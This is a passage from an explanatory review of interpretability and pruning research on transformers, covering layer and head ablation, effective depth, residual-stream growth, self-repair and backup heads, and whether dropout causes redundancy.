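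Shrestha and colleagues also tested Minitron, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with half its layers removed and far more training after pruning. Its developers trained it on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. After Shrestha and colleagues trained it further, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the original's score. Minitron's developers report better results after additional training on maths, code and instructions, so this is not the best such a model can do.

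### Single layers and single digits

Shrestha and colleagues removed one layer at a time from Qwen, Llama and Mistral, without healing, to see what pruning had damaged. Removing some layers, such as several early ones in Qwen and some deeper ones in Llama, made almost no difference. Removing certain others sharply lowered scores on GSM8K or HumanEval+, and the depth of these layers differed between the models and between the two tests. XSUM scores mostly stayed stable, except where the model began to produce garbled text.

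Pruning often makes text garbled or repetitive, which could by itself ruin a written solution. But the text remained largely fluent near the layers whose removal lowered Qwen's and Llama's scores most sharply. Removing layer 24 from Mistral made it ramble after giving a valid answer but did not lower its scores.

The mistakes were often simple. In one solution, a pruned model correctly worked out that 32 chickens each laid 6 eggs a day, but calculated 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192. Its next calculation, 364 × 7, was also wrong.

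Shrestha and colleagues isolated this problem with 200 short sums, such as (7 + 5) − 6, whose answers are single digits. They checked whether the model's most probable next token was the correct digit. The model did not have to show any working, so it could not fail by losing track of a long solution. Removing single layers near the middle of Llama greatly reduced accuracy, and these were largely the same layers whose removal hurt performance on GSM8K.

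The test shows that the damage goes beyond writing long answers. It does not establish that the missing layers did the arithmetic, because a model would also fail if it could no longer read the digits or move them to the position where it has to answer. A control task in the same format, such as repeating one of the digits, would help distinguish these cases.

With a quarter of the layers removed, accuracy on the sums averaged 29% across three models. Healing raised Llama's accuracy to about 50%, compared with 60% for the original model. Minitron scored 13%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

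Pruning caused a similar loss of basic skills in coding. Without layer 23 of its 28, Qwen made far more bracket-matching errors, which stop a program from running. One pruned model, for example, closed a square bracket with a round one. Such errors persisted after healing, especially on MBPP+, where the model has to write a program from a description in words, whereas HumanEval+ prompts already contain the program's first lines.

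### How later layers use earlier ones

Deleting a layer from a model shows how much the output suffers, but not whether other layers were using that layer's results. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured this directly, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B on ten GSM8K problems. They ran each problem normally and recorded what every layer added to the residual stream. Then they skipped one layer, let the change run through the rest of the model, and calculated how much each later layer's contribution had changed:

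change = ‖f(l) − f′(l)‖ / ‖f(l)‖

Here f(l) is what layer l adds in the normal run, and f′(l) is what it adds when the earlier layer is deleted. In the three-layer example from the start, deleting the second layer reduced the third layer's addition from 6.6 to 6, a change of 9%. Csordás and colleagues took the largest change over all positions and problems, because a model might need some layers only occasionally.

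Skipping a layer in the first half often changed the later layers' contributions a great deal. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, but it affected the final probabilities about as much as skipping an early layer. The late layers therefore seem to make useful contributions that are largely independent of one another.

In a second version of the test, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only up to some position in the text and measured the effect only at later positions. Layers in the second half of the model, except for a few at the very top, then had almost no effect. They conclude that these layers refine the prediction of the next token and do not compute intermediate results for later use.

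The design of a transformer guarantees part of this result. The last layer's output at one position cannot reach another position, because no attention step follows it. The test also used text that was fixed in advance. When a model generates its own solution, the late layers help determine the next token, and every later position can attend to that token, so a small error in the last layers could still spoil the rest of a calculation.

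The logit lens provides further evidence for refinement. It converts the residual stream after each layer into token scores, as if that layer were the last. From around the middle of the model, these early predictions rapidly became more like the final ones.

Csordás and colleagues tested whether models use more of their depth on harder problems. They used a depth score, the average position of the layers weighted by their influence on later tokens. The score did not rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. However, small transformers that they trained from scratch on maths did use deeper layers for later steps of a calculation, so a fixed depth of processing is not inevitable in transformers.

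They also paired each layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B with each layer of Qwen2.5-14B and fitted a matrix for each pair to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller model's. The predictions were most accurate between layers at the same relative depth, such as a third of the way through each model. The larger model appears to spread similar processing over more layers instead of adding new kinds of processing at the end.

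### Measuring effective depth

The part of a model in which layers build up new results, before the refinement begins, is often called its effective depth. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, looked for the boundary in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used three definitions:

- the layer at which contributions stop pointing against the stream, on average, and begin to point along it;
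- the layer at which the difference between the logit lens's probabilities and the final ones falls below half its maximum;
- the layer at which the five likeliest tokens under the logit lens first overlap with the final five by more than 30%.

Larger models had more effective layers, but these made up a similar share of all layers, or a slightly higher one under the second and third definitions. The share was nearly the same in ordinary models and in versions trained to reason at length before answering. The reasoning versions probably do better because they write more steps, not because they use more layers for each token. The share also did not rise consistently from everyday sentence completion to school maths to competition maths.

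The three definitions place the boundary at layers 30, 40 and 45 of the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B on GSM8K, or between 65% and 96% of the way through. The second definition placed it at layer 1 for a small reasoning model on GSM8K, but at layer 24 for the same model on competition maths. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are somewhat unstable. The measures are more useful for comparing similar models than for estimating how many layers a model could lose.

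### A running sum that outgrows its layers

The most widely discussed explanation for the small effect of deep layers is where current models place their normalisation. Because each layer normalises only its own input, nothing scales the running sum back down. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a short derivation of what follows. If every layer adds a vector of length 1, and the vectors point in unrelated directions, the squared length of the sum after L layers is on average L:

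E‖h(1) + h(2) + … + h(L)‖² = L

One more vector at right angles to the sum turns it by 27 degrees after 4 layers, when the sum has a length of about 2, but by only 6 degrees after 100 layers, when its length is about 10. To matter as much as an early layer, a layer that comes after L others has to add a longer vector, about √L in length.

Layers can learn to do this, and their outputs do grow with depth. But Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B the outputs grew more slowly than the stream. They point out that most training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which discourages the layers from catching up.

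The same growth weakens the training signal. Li, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Mix-LN*, show that a small change in a layer's input affects its output approximately as:

∂x(l+1)/∂x(l) ≈ I + J/σ

I is the identity matrix, which represents the residual connection, J describes the layer's response to its normalised input, and σ is the standard deviation of the numbers in the stream. As σ grows, the second term shrinks and the layer behaves more as if it were not there. In the older design, which normalises after the addition, the whole expression is divided by σ. The gradient then shrinks at every layer as it travels back, and too little reaches the early layers.

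Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, call the weakness of deep layers the curse of depth. They state that the variance of the residual stream, σ², grows exponentially with depth, but their proof shows only that the growth is between linear and exponential. The proof implies that very deep layers do almost nothing if the growth is exponential, but not if it is linear.

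Comparisons between the two designs support the basic idea. Li and colleagues found that removing late layers from BERT-Large, which has the older design, did more harm than removing early ones, the reverse of what happened in Llama-2-7B. Because those models differ in many other ways, the team also trained two 12-layer models with 130 million parameters that differed only in their normalisation, and found the same pattern. In the older design, the last three layers were critical and most early ones were not, while in the newer design most layers after the first could be removed with little loss.

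*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) varied only the number of layers, from 12 to 32. The variance at the last layer rose with depth, and the layers of the deeper models were less effective and more redundant on average.

### Two remedies and a different way to train

If normalisation causes the problem, changing it should make the deep layers more useful. Mix-LN uses the older design in the first quarter of the layers and the newer one in the rest. LayerNorm scaling, which Sun and colleagues propose, keeps the newer design but multiplies the normalised input of layer l by 1/√l. Deeper layers then tend to produce smaller outputs, so the running sum grows more slowly. In a model with 130 million parameters, LayerNorm scaling kept the variance in the deepest layers to about 25, instead of 175.

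Sun and colleagues compared the two methods in models of four sizes. The table gives perplexity.

| Parameters | Ordinary | Mix-LN | LayerNorm scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 26.73 | 26.07 | 25.76 |
| 250 million | 21.92 | 21.39 | 20.35 |
| 350 million | 19.58 | 1,363 | 18.20 |
| 1 billion | 17.02 | 1,415 | 15.71 |

The perplexities above 1,000 mean that training failed. Li and colleagues had successfully trained a 1-billion-parameter model with Mix-LN on fewer tokens, reducing perplexity from 18.65 to 18.18. At 7 billion parameters, they could keep training stable only by restricting the older design to about 6% of the layers and raising the learning rate more slowly at the start. Training was stable with LayerNorm scaling, which lowered the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model from 2.69 to 2.50.

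In small models, both methods also made removing the deep layers more damaging. With LayerNorm scaling, the damage from deleting a single layer varied less from layer to layer. A model that uses its depth better should therefore be harder to prune.

A later test by another group was less favourable. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 200 and 400 billion tokens. Sun and colleagues had used far fewer, 20 billion, for their 7-billion-parameter model. LayerNorm scaling barely changed the loss, and models trained with it used their late layers slightly less than ordinary models did, by the measures of Csordás and colleagues.

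Kapl and colleagues were mainly interested in models that grow during training. These models start with four layers and repeatedly gain four more, which are copied from the middle of the network and then train separately. The existing method, MIDAS, copies a fixed block, while their variant, LIDAS, copies the layers around the exact middle. The table gives results for the larger models. The reasoning exercises are artificial tasks, such as keeping track of the values of variables.

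| Training | Loss | Maths word problems | Reasoning exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.96 | 13.8% | 34.8% |
| LayerNorm scaling | 1.97 | 11.0% | 44.4% |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.1% | 40.9% |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.6% | 47.3% |

Kapl and colleagues write that the small gains from LayerNorm scaling disappear in the larger model. That holds for the loss and the word problems, but the model with LayerNorm scaling scored almost ten points higher than the ordinary model on the reasoning exercises.

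The grown models relied more on their late layers. On one exercise, the ordinary model came close to its final accuracy by layer 18 of 24, while the grown models kept improving until the last layer. Skipping late layers also hurt the grown models more, but swapping blocks of four layers in the middle hurt them less. Copying had produced blocks that could do similar work in a different order, but the model still needed all of them.

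The growing sum may also limit how deep a model can usefully be. *LayerRoPE* (2026) proposes a way to build very deep models and compares it with existing methods at up to 512 layers, tuning the learning rate for each. Models with ordinary normalisation kept improving up to 256 layers but got worse at 512. Models with LayerNorm scaling got worse beyond 96. Most current models have far fewer than 256 layers, so their deep layers probably still lower the loss, even if each contributes little.

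### Layers that average out each other's errors

Many small contributions can add up to a useful one if the layers make different errors. Liu and colleagues, who found that the loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to depth, also measured the angle by which each layer turns the residual stream in Pythia models of different depths. The average angle for the layers between the first and last fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. If all layers wrote vectors of equal length in unrelated directions, the growing sum would make the average angle fall more slowly, in inverse proportion to about the square root of the depth. The growing sum is therefore probably not the only reason each layer turns the stream less in deeper models.

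Liu and colleagues inferred averaging from such measurements. In *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a model with only attention steps, which is simple enough to show this averaging exactly. Each input is a set of labelled examples and one unlabelled example, and the model has to average the labels of the two examples most like the unlabelled one.

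Each layer makes its own estimate, and the output is the average of all the estimates. If A is the average squared error of a single layer and C is the average product of the errors of two different layers, the squared error of a model with L layers is:

error = C + (A − C)/L

C is the part of the error that the layers share, so averaging cannot remove it. The rest differs between layers and partly cancels. In trained models, A and C settled at constant values as depth increased, so the error approached a fixed minimum, and the gap above that minimum shrank in inverse proportion to the number of layers.

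The formula also shows why such a model would tolerate pruning. Suppose A is 4 and C is 1. A single layer then has an error of 4, and 16 layers have an error of 1.19. Removing one of the 16 and averaging the rest raises the error only to 1.20, and removing eight raises it to 1.38.

However, averaging is built into this model, because all its layers read the same unchanged examples and no layer can use another's result. The experiment offers a reason why the layers end up doing similar work. Standard attention lets each layer focus on the relevant examples by itself. With a simplified linear form of attention, which cannot do this, the error stopped falling after one or two layers. Peng and colleagues saw similar signs of inverse scaling when they made the model more like a standard transformer, but even that version is far from a language model solving maths problems.

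### Wasted, averaging or specialised

Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a deep layer changes the output, so the deep layers are not simply wasted. But ordinary training evidently gets less out of depth than it could. The best evidence is that the grown models of Kapl and colleagues solved more word problems than ordinarily trained models with the same number of layers.

Averaging explains well why late layers make small, independent contributions and why many models can lose a few layers with little harm to performance. It explains less well why deleting a single layer can wreck arithmetic, as Shrestha and colleagues found, because losing one of many similar layers should barely change their average. Averaging could still be consistent with this finding if layers average within groups, as Liu and colleagues suggest, and the group for arithmetic has only one or two layers.

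Even if no layer were specialised, small errors could add up in a long written solution. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens and fails if any of them is wrong. If each token is right 99.9% of the time, the whole solution is right 90% of the time, but at 99% per token it is right only 37% of the time. This accumulation of errors probably explains part of the damage on GSM8K, but not the failures on single-digit sums, where only one token counts.

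Those failures are the main evidence that some layers do specialised work that multiple-choice tests don't detect. But these layers are not always deep. In Llama, removing layers near the middle harmed arithmetic most, and removing some deeper layers had little effect. This fits the finding by Csordás and colleagues that the first half of the network computes the results that other layers need and the second half refines them. Qwen fits it less well, because its arithmetic depended on deeper layers, and its bracket matching on a layer more than four-fifths of the way through the network.

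## Whether dropout causes the redundancy

Comparisons of LayerDrop and DropHead with ordinary training showed that training a transformer with layers or heads missing makes it better at working without them. But models trained with neither method often tolerate removals too, and ordinary dropout is a plausible cause. It sets scattered numbers in the network to zero throughout training, which could make the network robust to damage in general. This idea goes back to a study of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each.

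### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied the task that Li and Janson later used to compare ablation methods. The model has to end a sentence by naming the recipient, or indirect object. If Mary and John are at a store and John gives someone a drink, the right answer is Mary. They measured performance by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences.

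Wang and colleagues traced the answer to three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0), which they called name movers. At the end of the sentence, these heads attend mostly to Mary and copy the name to the output. To see whether other heads did the same job, they ablated all three at once by replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

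Other heads had made up for the loss. Wang and colleagues searched again for heads with a direct effect on the logits, and named the eight strongest backup name movers. Most of these were already active before the ablation. Four behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and the other two copied John.

Ablating heads one at a time is a poor way to find the backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of removing each one from the intact model. A backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ranking heads by how much their importance grew after the three name movers were removed raised this to 94%.

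Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout caused the compensation by rewarding the model for coping with faulty parts, but they did not test this. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* reports that GPT-2 was trained with a drop rate of 0.1, but this was ordinary dropout, which almost never zeroes all 64 numbers in a head's output at once.

Dropout might still have nearly removed a name mover by zeroing its attention weights. GPT-2's predecessor also applied dropout to these weights. If GPT-2 did too, a head that depends on a single weight, the one pointing to Mary, would have lost its main input in a tenth of training steps. But all three name movers would have lost it together in only one step in a thousand, which is a weak incentive to maintain eight more heads for the same job.

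In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), fine-tuning GPT-2 small on sentences of this kind increased the self-repair of one name mover. The paper similarly suggests that dropout may have helped create more backup heads. Fine-tuning a second copy without dropout would test this.

### The Hydra effect in a model without dropout

McGrath and colleagues looked for compensation in a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from the Chinchilla family. The model was trained without dropout, stochastic depth or layer dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played, and tracked the logit of the token the intact model preferred.

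For every prompt, they ablated one attention or feed-forward step at a time, using its outputs on 15 other prompts as replacements. They then compared the direct effects of the later steps before and after the ablation, and added up the changes:

compensation = Σ (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before)

Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where the later steps restored about 70% of the loss in the token's logit. In one example, ablating layer 18's attention step made layer 20's attention step contribute substantially more. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

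Compensation was also very predictable at some depths. At layer 23, a straight line relating a step's direct effect to the compensation for its loss accounted for 92% of the variation between prompts. But compensation in the later layers was never complete on average.

Later attention steps may add more to the preferred token's logit, as in layer 20, and later feed-forward steps, which tend to lower that logit, may lower it less. The total compensation includes both changes, but by layer 23 almost all of it came from the feed-forward steps.

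When a component is removed, a later one can offset part of the loss by suppressing the logit less, which does not require a backup component. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a component that raises a logit and a later one that cancels 70% of whatever the first adds. If the first adds 1.0, the pair adds 0.3. Removing the first component also ends the cancellation, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The usual definition counts the other 0.7 as self-repair, even though nothing has taken over the missing component's work.

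McGrath and colleagues showed that self-repair can arise in a model trained without dropout, and they write that this disproves the dropout hypothesis. But dropout could still have increased the number or strength of GPT-2 small's backup heads. Their result doesn't show what GPT-2 small would have looked like without dropout, because the two models differ in size and training data, and the experiments removed single heads from GPT-2 small but whole attention or feed-forward steps from the other model.

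Their finding does agree with one from image recognition. Veit and colleagues found that a ResNet trained at full depth tolerated single deletions almost as well as one trained with stochastic depth. McGrath and colleagues offer a conjecture, which they call natural dropout, to explain why a model would learn to survive damage that never occurs in use. If weight updates occasionally break a component during training, a model that can cope with the break will do better. Nobody has shown that such breaks happen often enough to matter.

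An informal test on GPT-Neo, an open model that the tester took to be free of dropout, also found compensation. Removing any of three heads from the intact model improved its predictions of a repeated sequence, but after a fourth head was gone, removing the three made the predictions worse. The tester had the impression that compensation is weaker without dropout. This impression deserves very little weight because it rests on one model and one artificial task, with no matched model for comparison.

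### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also occurs for single heads on a wide range of text. They defined it as the part of the logit change that the head's own lost contribution does not explain:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens from The Pile, its training data, and ablated its heads one at a time. Many heads showed self-repair, especially in the later layers. The same was true of other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B.

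Of these models, GPT-2 used a dropout rate of 0.1, Pythia's published training settings list a rate of zero, and Llama's developers do not report using any. Self-repair for single heads therefore does not depend on dropout either. The comparison can't show how much dropout adds, since the models also differ in size, design and training data.

The repair was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. The later components restored almost nothing for some tokens, but for others they restored more than the head had contributed, so the model did better without the head. For some heads with a large direct effect, the size of that effect had no clear relation to the damage from removing them.

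Some of the repair comes from the last normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a scale factor that grows with the stream's size. If S is the factor before the ablation and S′ the factor after it, then, with no other response from later components:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5. If removing the head shrinks the stream so that S/S′ is 1.02, the first term adds 0.3 and the second subtracts 0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output.

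Rushing and Nanda saw this most clearly in the last layer of Pythia-160M. The model runs its attention and feed-forward steps in parallel, so only the normalisation comes after a head in that layer. On the tokens where one head contributed most, removing it shrank the scale factor in 91% of cases with resample ablation and in every case with zero ablation. Some self-repair therefore results from how the experimenter removes the head.

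Across models, they estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. They treat the figure as a rough sign that the mechanism matters, because the ratio varies greatly between tokens and they had to cap it at 0% and 100% before averaging.

A few neurons in the last feed-forward step account for much of the rest. Many of them normally lower the logit that the head raises, and lower it less once the head is removed. In Llama-7B, the most helpful of 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Which neurons compensate depends on the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

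Rushing and Nanda also suggest that several heads at different depths can do the same task, and that the earliest one to do it signals that the task is complete. If that head is missing, there is no signal, so a later head does the task instead. This extends the view of Greff and colleagues that successive blocks refine a shared estimate.

GPT-2's backup heads fit this account. They also move names in ordinary text, and they started doing this on the original task when Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. But other heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, do not seem to have substitutes, so the account cannot apply to the whole model.

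### Other explanations for self-repair

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair is mostly the release of existing opposition. They asked four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the total effect on the verdict.

Instead of deleting these core neurons, they changed the neurons' signal by degrees. On their scale, λ = 1 is the normal signal, 0 carries no information about the verdict, and −1 is the signal for the opposite verdict. At each setting they measured how much later components contributed to the right verdict. Between 1 and −1, the contribution E of a component was close to a straight line:

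E = own + γλ

Ahmad and colleagues found that lines fitted at three settings predicted the components' contributions at settings in between fairly well. They found no sign of a backup that stays at its resting level until the signal has weakened enough and then switches on. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the core, and 52 of these had a negative γ, which means their contributions moved in the opposite direction to the core's signal. The paper calls these components counterweights.

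Of the ten heads tested in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John, seven followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. However, that label also covers heads that help a little in the intact model and help more as the core signal weakens, because they too have a negative γ. Four of the original backup heads resembled name movers before the ablation, so a gradual takeover remains possible for some of them.

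The number of counterweights is also weak evidence of how common they are, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures come from different tasks, components and measures, so they do not contradict each other.

Both kinds of response can occur in one model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing, one by one, ten heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve information from earlier text. As more heads were removed, backup heads contributed more, and heads that suppress copied tokens suppressed them less. After the tenth removal, the suppression was almost gone. Pythia was trained without dropout, so both backup heads and counterweights can form without it.

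In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) look for the cause of the redundancy in the training text. An article about football mentions players, scores and stadiums, each of which is evidence of the topic. A model that learns separate components for the different kinds of evidence can lose one component and still recognise the topic using the others.

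They trained two small transformers of the same design on artificial sequences. In one model's data, each sequence had a hidden topic, and separate segments gave evidence about it. The other model's data had similar surface statistics but no shared topic. The Hydra effect was stronger in the model trained on shared topics. Dropout cannot explain this difference, because the models were otherwise trained in the same way. In a larger comparison, the effect appeared in a model trained on an artificial grammar with nested structure and in OLMo-1B, which was trained on natural text, but not in a model trained on text where each word depended only on the few before it.

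The theory behind the experiment predicts more compensation than McGrath and colleagues found. One of its theorems implies that removing a specialised component should not lower the correct token's average score at all, but in their results about 30% of the drop remained even where compensation was strongest. The experiments are better evidence that the training text matters than the theorem is.

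### Small networks trained with and without dropout

None of these results measures how much redundancy dropout itself adds. That requires training the same network with and without dropout, which takes little compute only for small networks.

*Exploring higher-order neural network node interactions with total correlation* (2024) compared pairs of classifiers that differed only in whether they trained with a drop rate of 0.5. Total correlation measures how much information the units of a layer share. It is the sum of the information in each unit minus the information in all of them together. Three units that always carry the same single bit have a total correlation of 3 − 1 = 2 bits.

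Dropout roughly doubled total correlation in the last hidden layer, from 51.9 to 98.1 in networks with two hidden layers and from 76.1 to 162.4 in networks with three. Total correlation fell slightly in the first hidden layer. However, units can share information that has nothing to do with the task, so a higher total correlation doesn't prove that one unit could replace another.

Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, measured only information about the correct answer, and separated two properties that people often treat as one. Redundancy is the average number of neurons that can each supply a piece of this information alone. Vulnerability is the average number of neurons whose loss would destroy it. If I stands for the amount of information about the answer, then:

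redundancy = Σ I(neuron i alone) / I(all neurons)

vulnerability = Σ I(what neuron i adds to all the others) / I(all neurons)

The table shows both measures for a layer of three neurons.

| How the neurons carry the answer | Redundancy | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Each neuron gives the whole answer | 3 | 0 |
| One neuron gives it, the others give nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Any two together give it, one alone gives nothing | 0 | 0 |
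| Only all three together give it | 0 | 3 |

The third arrangement survives the loss of any neuron although no neuron is a copy of another.

Gutknecht and colleagues trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. In some networks, they silenced one randomly chosen neuron of a five-neuron layer at every training step. This reduced the layer's vulnerability by a factor of about 100 and barely changed the network's accuracy. Redundancy rose only moderately, and only in the first of the three layers they compared.

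They then removed single neurons from the trained networks. Accuracy fell by less than 0.3% on average in the layers trained with dropout, compared with 2.8% to 16.9% in the same layers of ordinary networks. Dropout therefore made the networks much more tolerant of losing a neuron, with little sign of additional copies. DropHead may have reduced the damage from losing a dominant head in the same way, since both methods remove whole units. GPT-2's dropout is less similar, because zeroing scattered numbers removes far less of a layer's function than silencing one neuron in five.

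Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, studied redundancy by counting the different features a network represents. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the first network's activity into separate features, and gave less weight to rarely used features in the count. In small networks trained on logic puzzles, raising the dropout rate from 0 to 0.9 reduced the effective number of features by up to half, and the narrowest networks lost the most.

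Bereska and colleagues propose that dropout makes the network spread each feature over several neurons, which leaves room for fewer features. But accuracy also fell as the drop rate rose, so the networks may have had fewer features partly because they had learned less. Bereska and colleagues describe the result as exploratory and did not remove neurons to see whether the remaining features had become harder to destroy.

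Dropout's effect on redundancy may depend on the type of network. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) compared the neurons of image networks by the pictures that activate them most. Dropout made the neurons of VGG-13 more similar to one another and each neuron's pictures easier to interpret. It had little effect on two ResNets. Unlike VGG-13, ResNets and transformers have residual connections, but two ResNets are too few to attribute the difference to these connections.

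### Editing facts in matched language models

In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning compared matched runs of language models with and without ordinary dropout and found that models performed best without it. They also tested whether dropout made the facts stored in BERT harder to change.

The researchers shuffled the answers to factual statements, so that a person might get someone else's place of birth, and edited the models to give the new answers. They then tested each edit on other wordings of the same statement. If a model stores a fact in several places, an edit has to change all of them, or the old answer may return when the wording changes.

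One editing method, MEND, trains a small extra network that turns the gradient for a new fact into a change to the model's weights. After enough training, MEND edits succeeded more often in the BERT model trained without dropout. The other method, ReFT, leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the vectors inside the model as it runs. Dropout made no significant difference with ReFT.

Liu, Bauer and Manning suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, which makes the model harder to edit. They did not look for the copies, but their results are compatible with this explanation. The models trained without dropout were also better at predicting text, and a better model may be easier to edit for other reasons. The ReFT result does not support the explanation, but ReFT overrides the vectors directly, so it might succeed however many copies the weights contain.

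The experiments show that self-repair does not require dropout, but that dropout can add redundancy or tolerance in small networks, and in transformers when it removes whole layers or heads. Elhoushi and colleagues trained matched language models with up to 3.9 billion parameters, and layer dropout greatly reduced the damage from skipping layers. It is still unknown how much redundancy or tolerance ordinary dropout adds in a large language model. The largest matched models covered here for ordinary dropout are the Pythia models with 1.4 billion parameters, and Liu, Bauer and Manning did not remove heads or layers from them.

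They say they have released their trained models, so others could run the missing test without training new models. The test would involve ablating the heads of both versions on the same text and comparing how much of each head's direct effect the later components restore. Several training runs at each drop rate would be better than one, because even two runs with the same settings can end up with different backup heads.

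## What removal experiments show about where a function is carried out

The removal experiments on layers and heads seem to contradict each other, since half a network was dispensable in one case and a single layer was vital in another. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in whether whole layers or heads had been dropped during training, how much the researchers removed, whether they retrained the model afterwards, and which test they used.

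| Experiment | Trained with whole parts missing | Removed | Retrained before the test | Test and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veit and colleagues | No | 1 of 54 blocks | No | Image classification: little change for most blocks |
| Fan and colleagues | Yes | 8 of 16 layers | No | Predicting Wikipedia text: modest loss |
| Michel and colleagues | No | 1 encoder head, or 20% of all heads | No | Translation: little loss, but a sharp fall beyond 20% |
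| Voita and colleagues | No | 38 of 48 encoder heads | Yes | Translation: 0.15 BLEU lost |
| Zhou and colleagues | Yes | The most important encoder–decoder head in a layer | No | Translation: 0.70 BLEU lost, against 1.05 in an ordinary model |
| Gromov and colleagues | No | Up to about half the layers | Yes | Exam questions: little loss |
| Shrestha and colleagues | No | About a quarter of the layers | Yes | School maths: 26% to 76% of the score kept |
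| McGrath and colleagues | No | 1 attention or feed-forward step | No | Recalling facts: later steps restored up to about 70% of the loss |

The best evidence about where an ordinary model carries out a function comes from removing parts of a model that was trained intact and not retrained after the removal. Training with parts missing changes how a network works, and retraining gives the remaining parts a chance to take over. Even in these experiments, later components can mask the loss of a single part by compensating for it.

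### A head and its backup

Suppose a model has to choose between two names, and the logit of the correct name is 4 higher than that of the other. Head A contributes 3 of this difference, and other components contribute the remaining 1. Head B normally contributes nothing, but it contributes 2.5 when A is missing.

| Removed | Lead of the right name | Cost of the removal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 |
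| A | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 4 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 3 |

A's direct effect is 3, but its total effect is only 0.5. B scores zero on both measures, as would a head that has nothing to do with names. The effects of removing each head alone add up to 0.5, a sixth of the actual effect of removing both.

The gap can be larger in real networks. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) studied transformers trained to reverse or sort sequences. Removing a group of early components together did 14 times as much damage as expected from removing them individually.

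The Shapley value, which Ding and colleagues used to rank layers, gives each head a share of the performance lost when the heads are removed together. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) calculates a head's share by averaging the gain from switching it on over all the orders in which the heads could be switched on. Two heads have only two orders, and the result is the same whether one counts gains from adding heads or losses from removing them.

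| Order of removal | Cost of removing A | Cost of removing B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| B, then A | 3 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.75 | 1.25 |

The two Shapley values add up to 3, the effect of removing both heads, and B no longer looks useless. But these averages don't show whether one head is a backup for the other. The heads would get the same values in a model where A always adds 1.75 and B always adds 1.25, even though neither is a backup there.

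### Three claims about a component

"The model does this in head A" can mean that A carries out the function in the intact model, that the model needs A for the function, or that no other part of the model can carry it out. Each claim requires a different experiment.

| Claim | Experiment | Result for head A |
|---|---|---|
| It does the work in the intact model | Measure its direct effect | True: it supplies 3 of the 4 |
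| The model needs it | Remove it alone, without retraining | Mostly false: the cost is 0.5 |
| Nothing else can do the work | Remove it together with possible substitutes | False: B can supply 2.5 |

The direct effect is a poor measure of what a component contributes through other components. A head that influences where later heads attend may add nothing to the logits directly. To find its contribution, an experimenter has to trace its output through those later heads.

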